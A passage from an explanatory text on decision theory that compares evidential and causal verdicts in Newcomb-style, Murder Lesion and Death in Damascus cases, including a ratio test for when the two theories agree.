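The average-effect rule and the regret decision criterion disagree in three rows of the table: the casino, Murder Lesion and Death in Damascus. In each, the best option depends on the hidden state. The two rules can disagree only in such cases, because learning an inclination only changes the weights on the dependency hypotheses, and an option that is better under all of them remains better whatever the weights are.

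Where the best option depends on the hidden state, the inclination can change the verdict but doesn't always. Mary's probability of having the lesion starts at 0.2, and she should shoot if it is below 0.25. If feeling inclined to shoot raised it only to 0.24, she should still shoot. Even with Joyce's figures, the inclination changes the verdict only for women who want to shoot, since a woman inclined to refrain should shoot under both rules.

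Whether the evidential and causal theories agree once the agent knows its inclination is a separate matter. When one option is better in every state, the test is Khan's ratio. Let g be what the better option adds for certain, s the difference in value between the good and bad hidden states, and d the amount by which choosing that option still raises the probability of the bad one. The theories agree as long as

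d < g / s

The ratio is about 0.13 for Susan and 0.001 in Newcomb's problem. Susan's d of 0.41, in the version with residual dependence, is far above her ratio. A residual dependence of 0.05 would be too small to matter for Susan, but in Newcomb's problem it would make an evidential agent leave the thousand dollars behind. If the transparent box held $100,000, the ratio would be 0.1, and a residual dependence of 0.05 would no longer change the agent's choice.

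When no option is better in every state, the two theories must also use the same probabilities for the hidden state to be sure of agreeing, as the popcorn problem showed. Suppose reflecting on her motives makes Mary's probability of having the lesion the same whether she shoots or refrains. If that probability is 0.36, halfway between the original two, the evidential formula favours refraining. If it is 0.2, the overall rate, the formula favours shooting. An evidential agent who ends at 0.36 therefore disagrees with a causal agent who stays at 0.2, even though the evidential agent's act is no longer evidence of the lesion.

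Khan sorts two-option problems by their payoffs. The smoking problem belongs with Newcomb's, and Murder Lesion with Death in Damascus. The casino's payoffs make it a version of Damascus with no penalty for moving. Yet the gambler can reverse his inclination once and stop, while Tereza can't. Payoffs determine whether an inclination could be worth consulting. Whether one can act on it and stop also depends on whether the hidden state is tied to the inclination or to the final choice.
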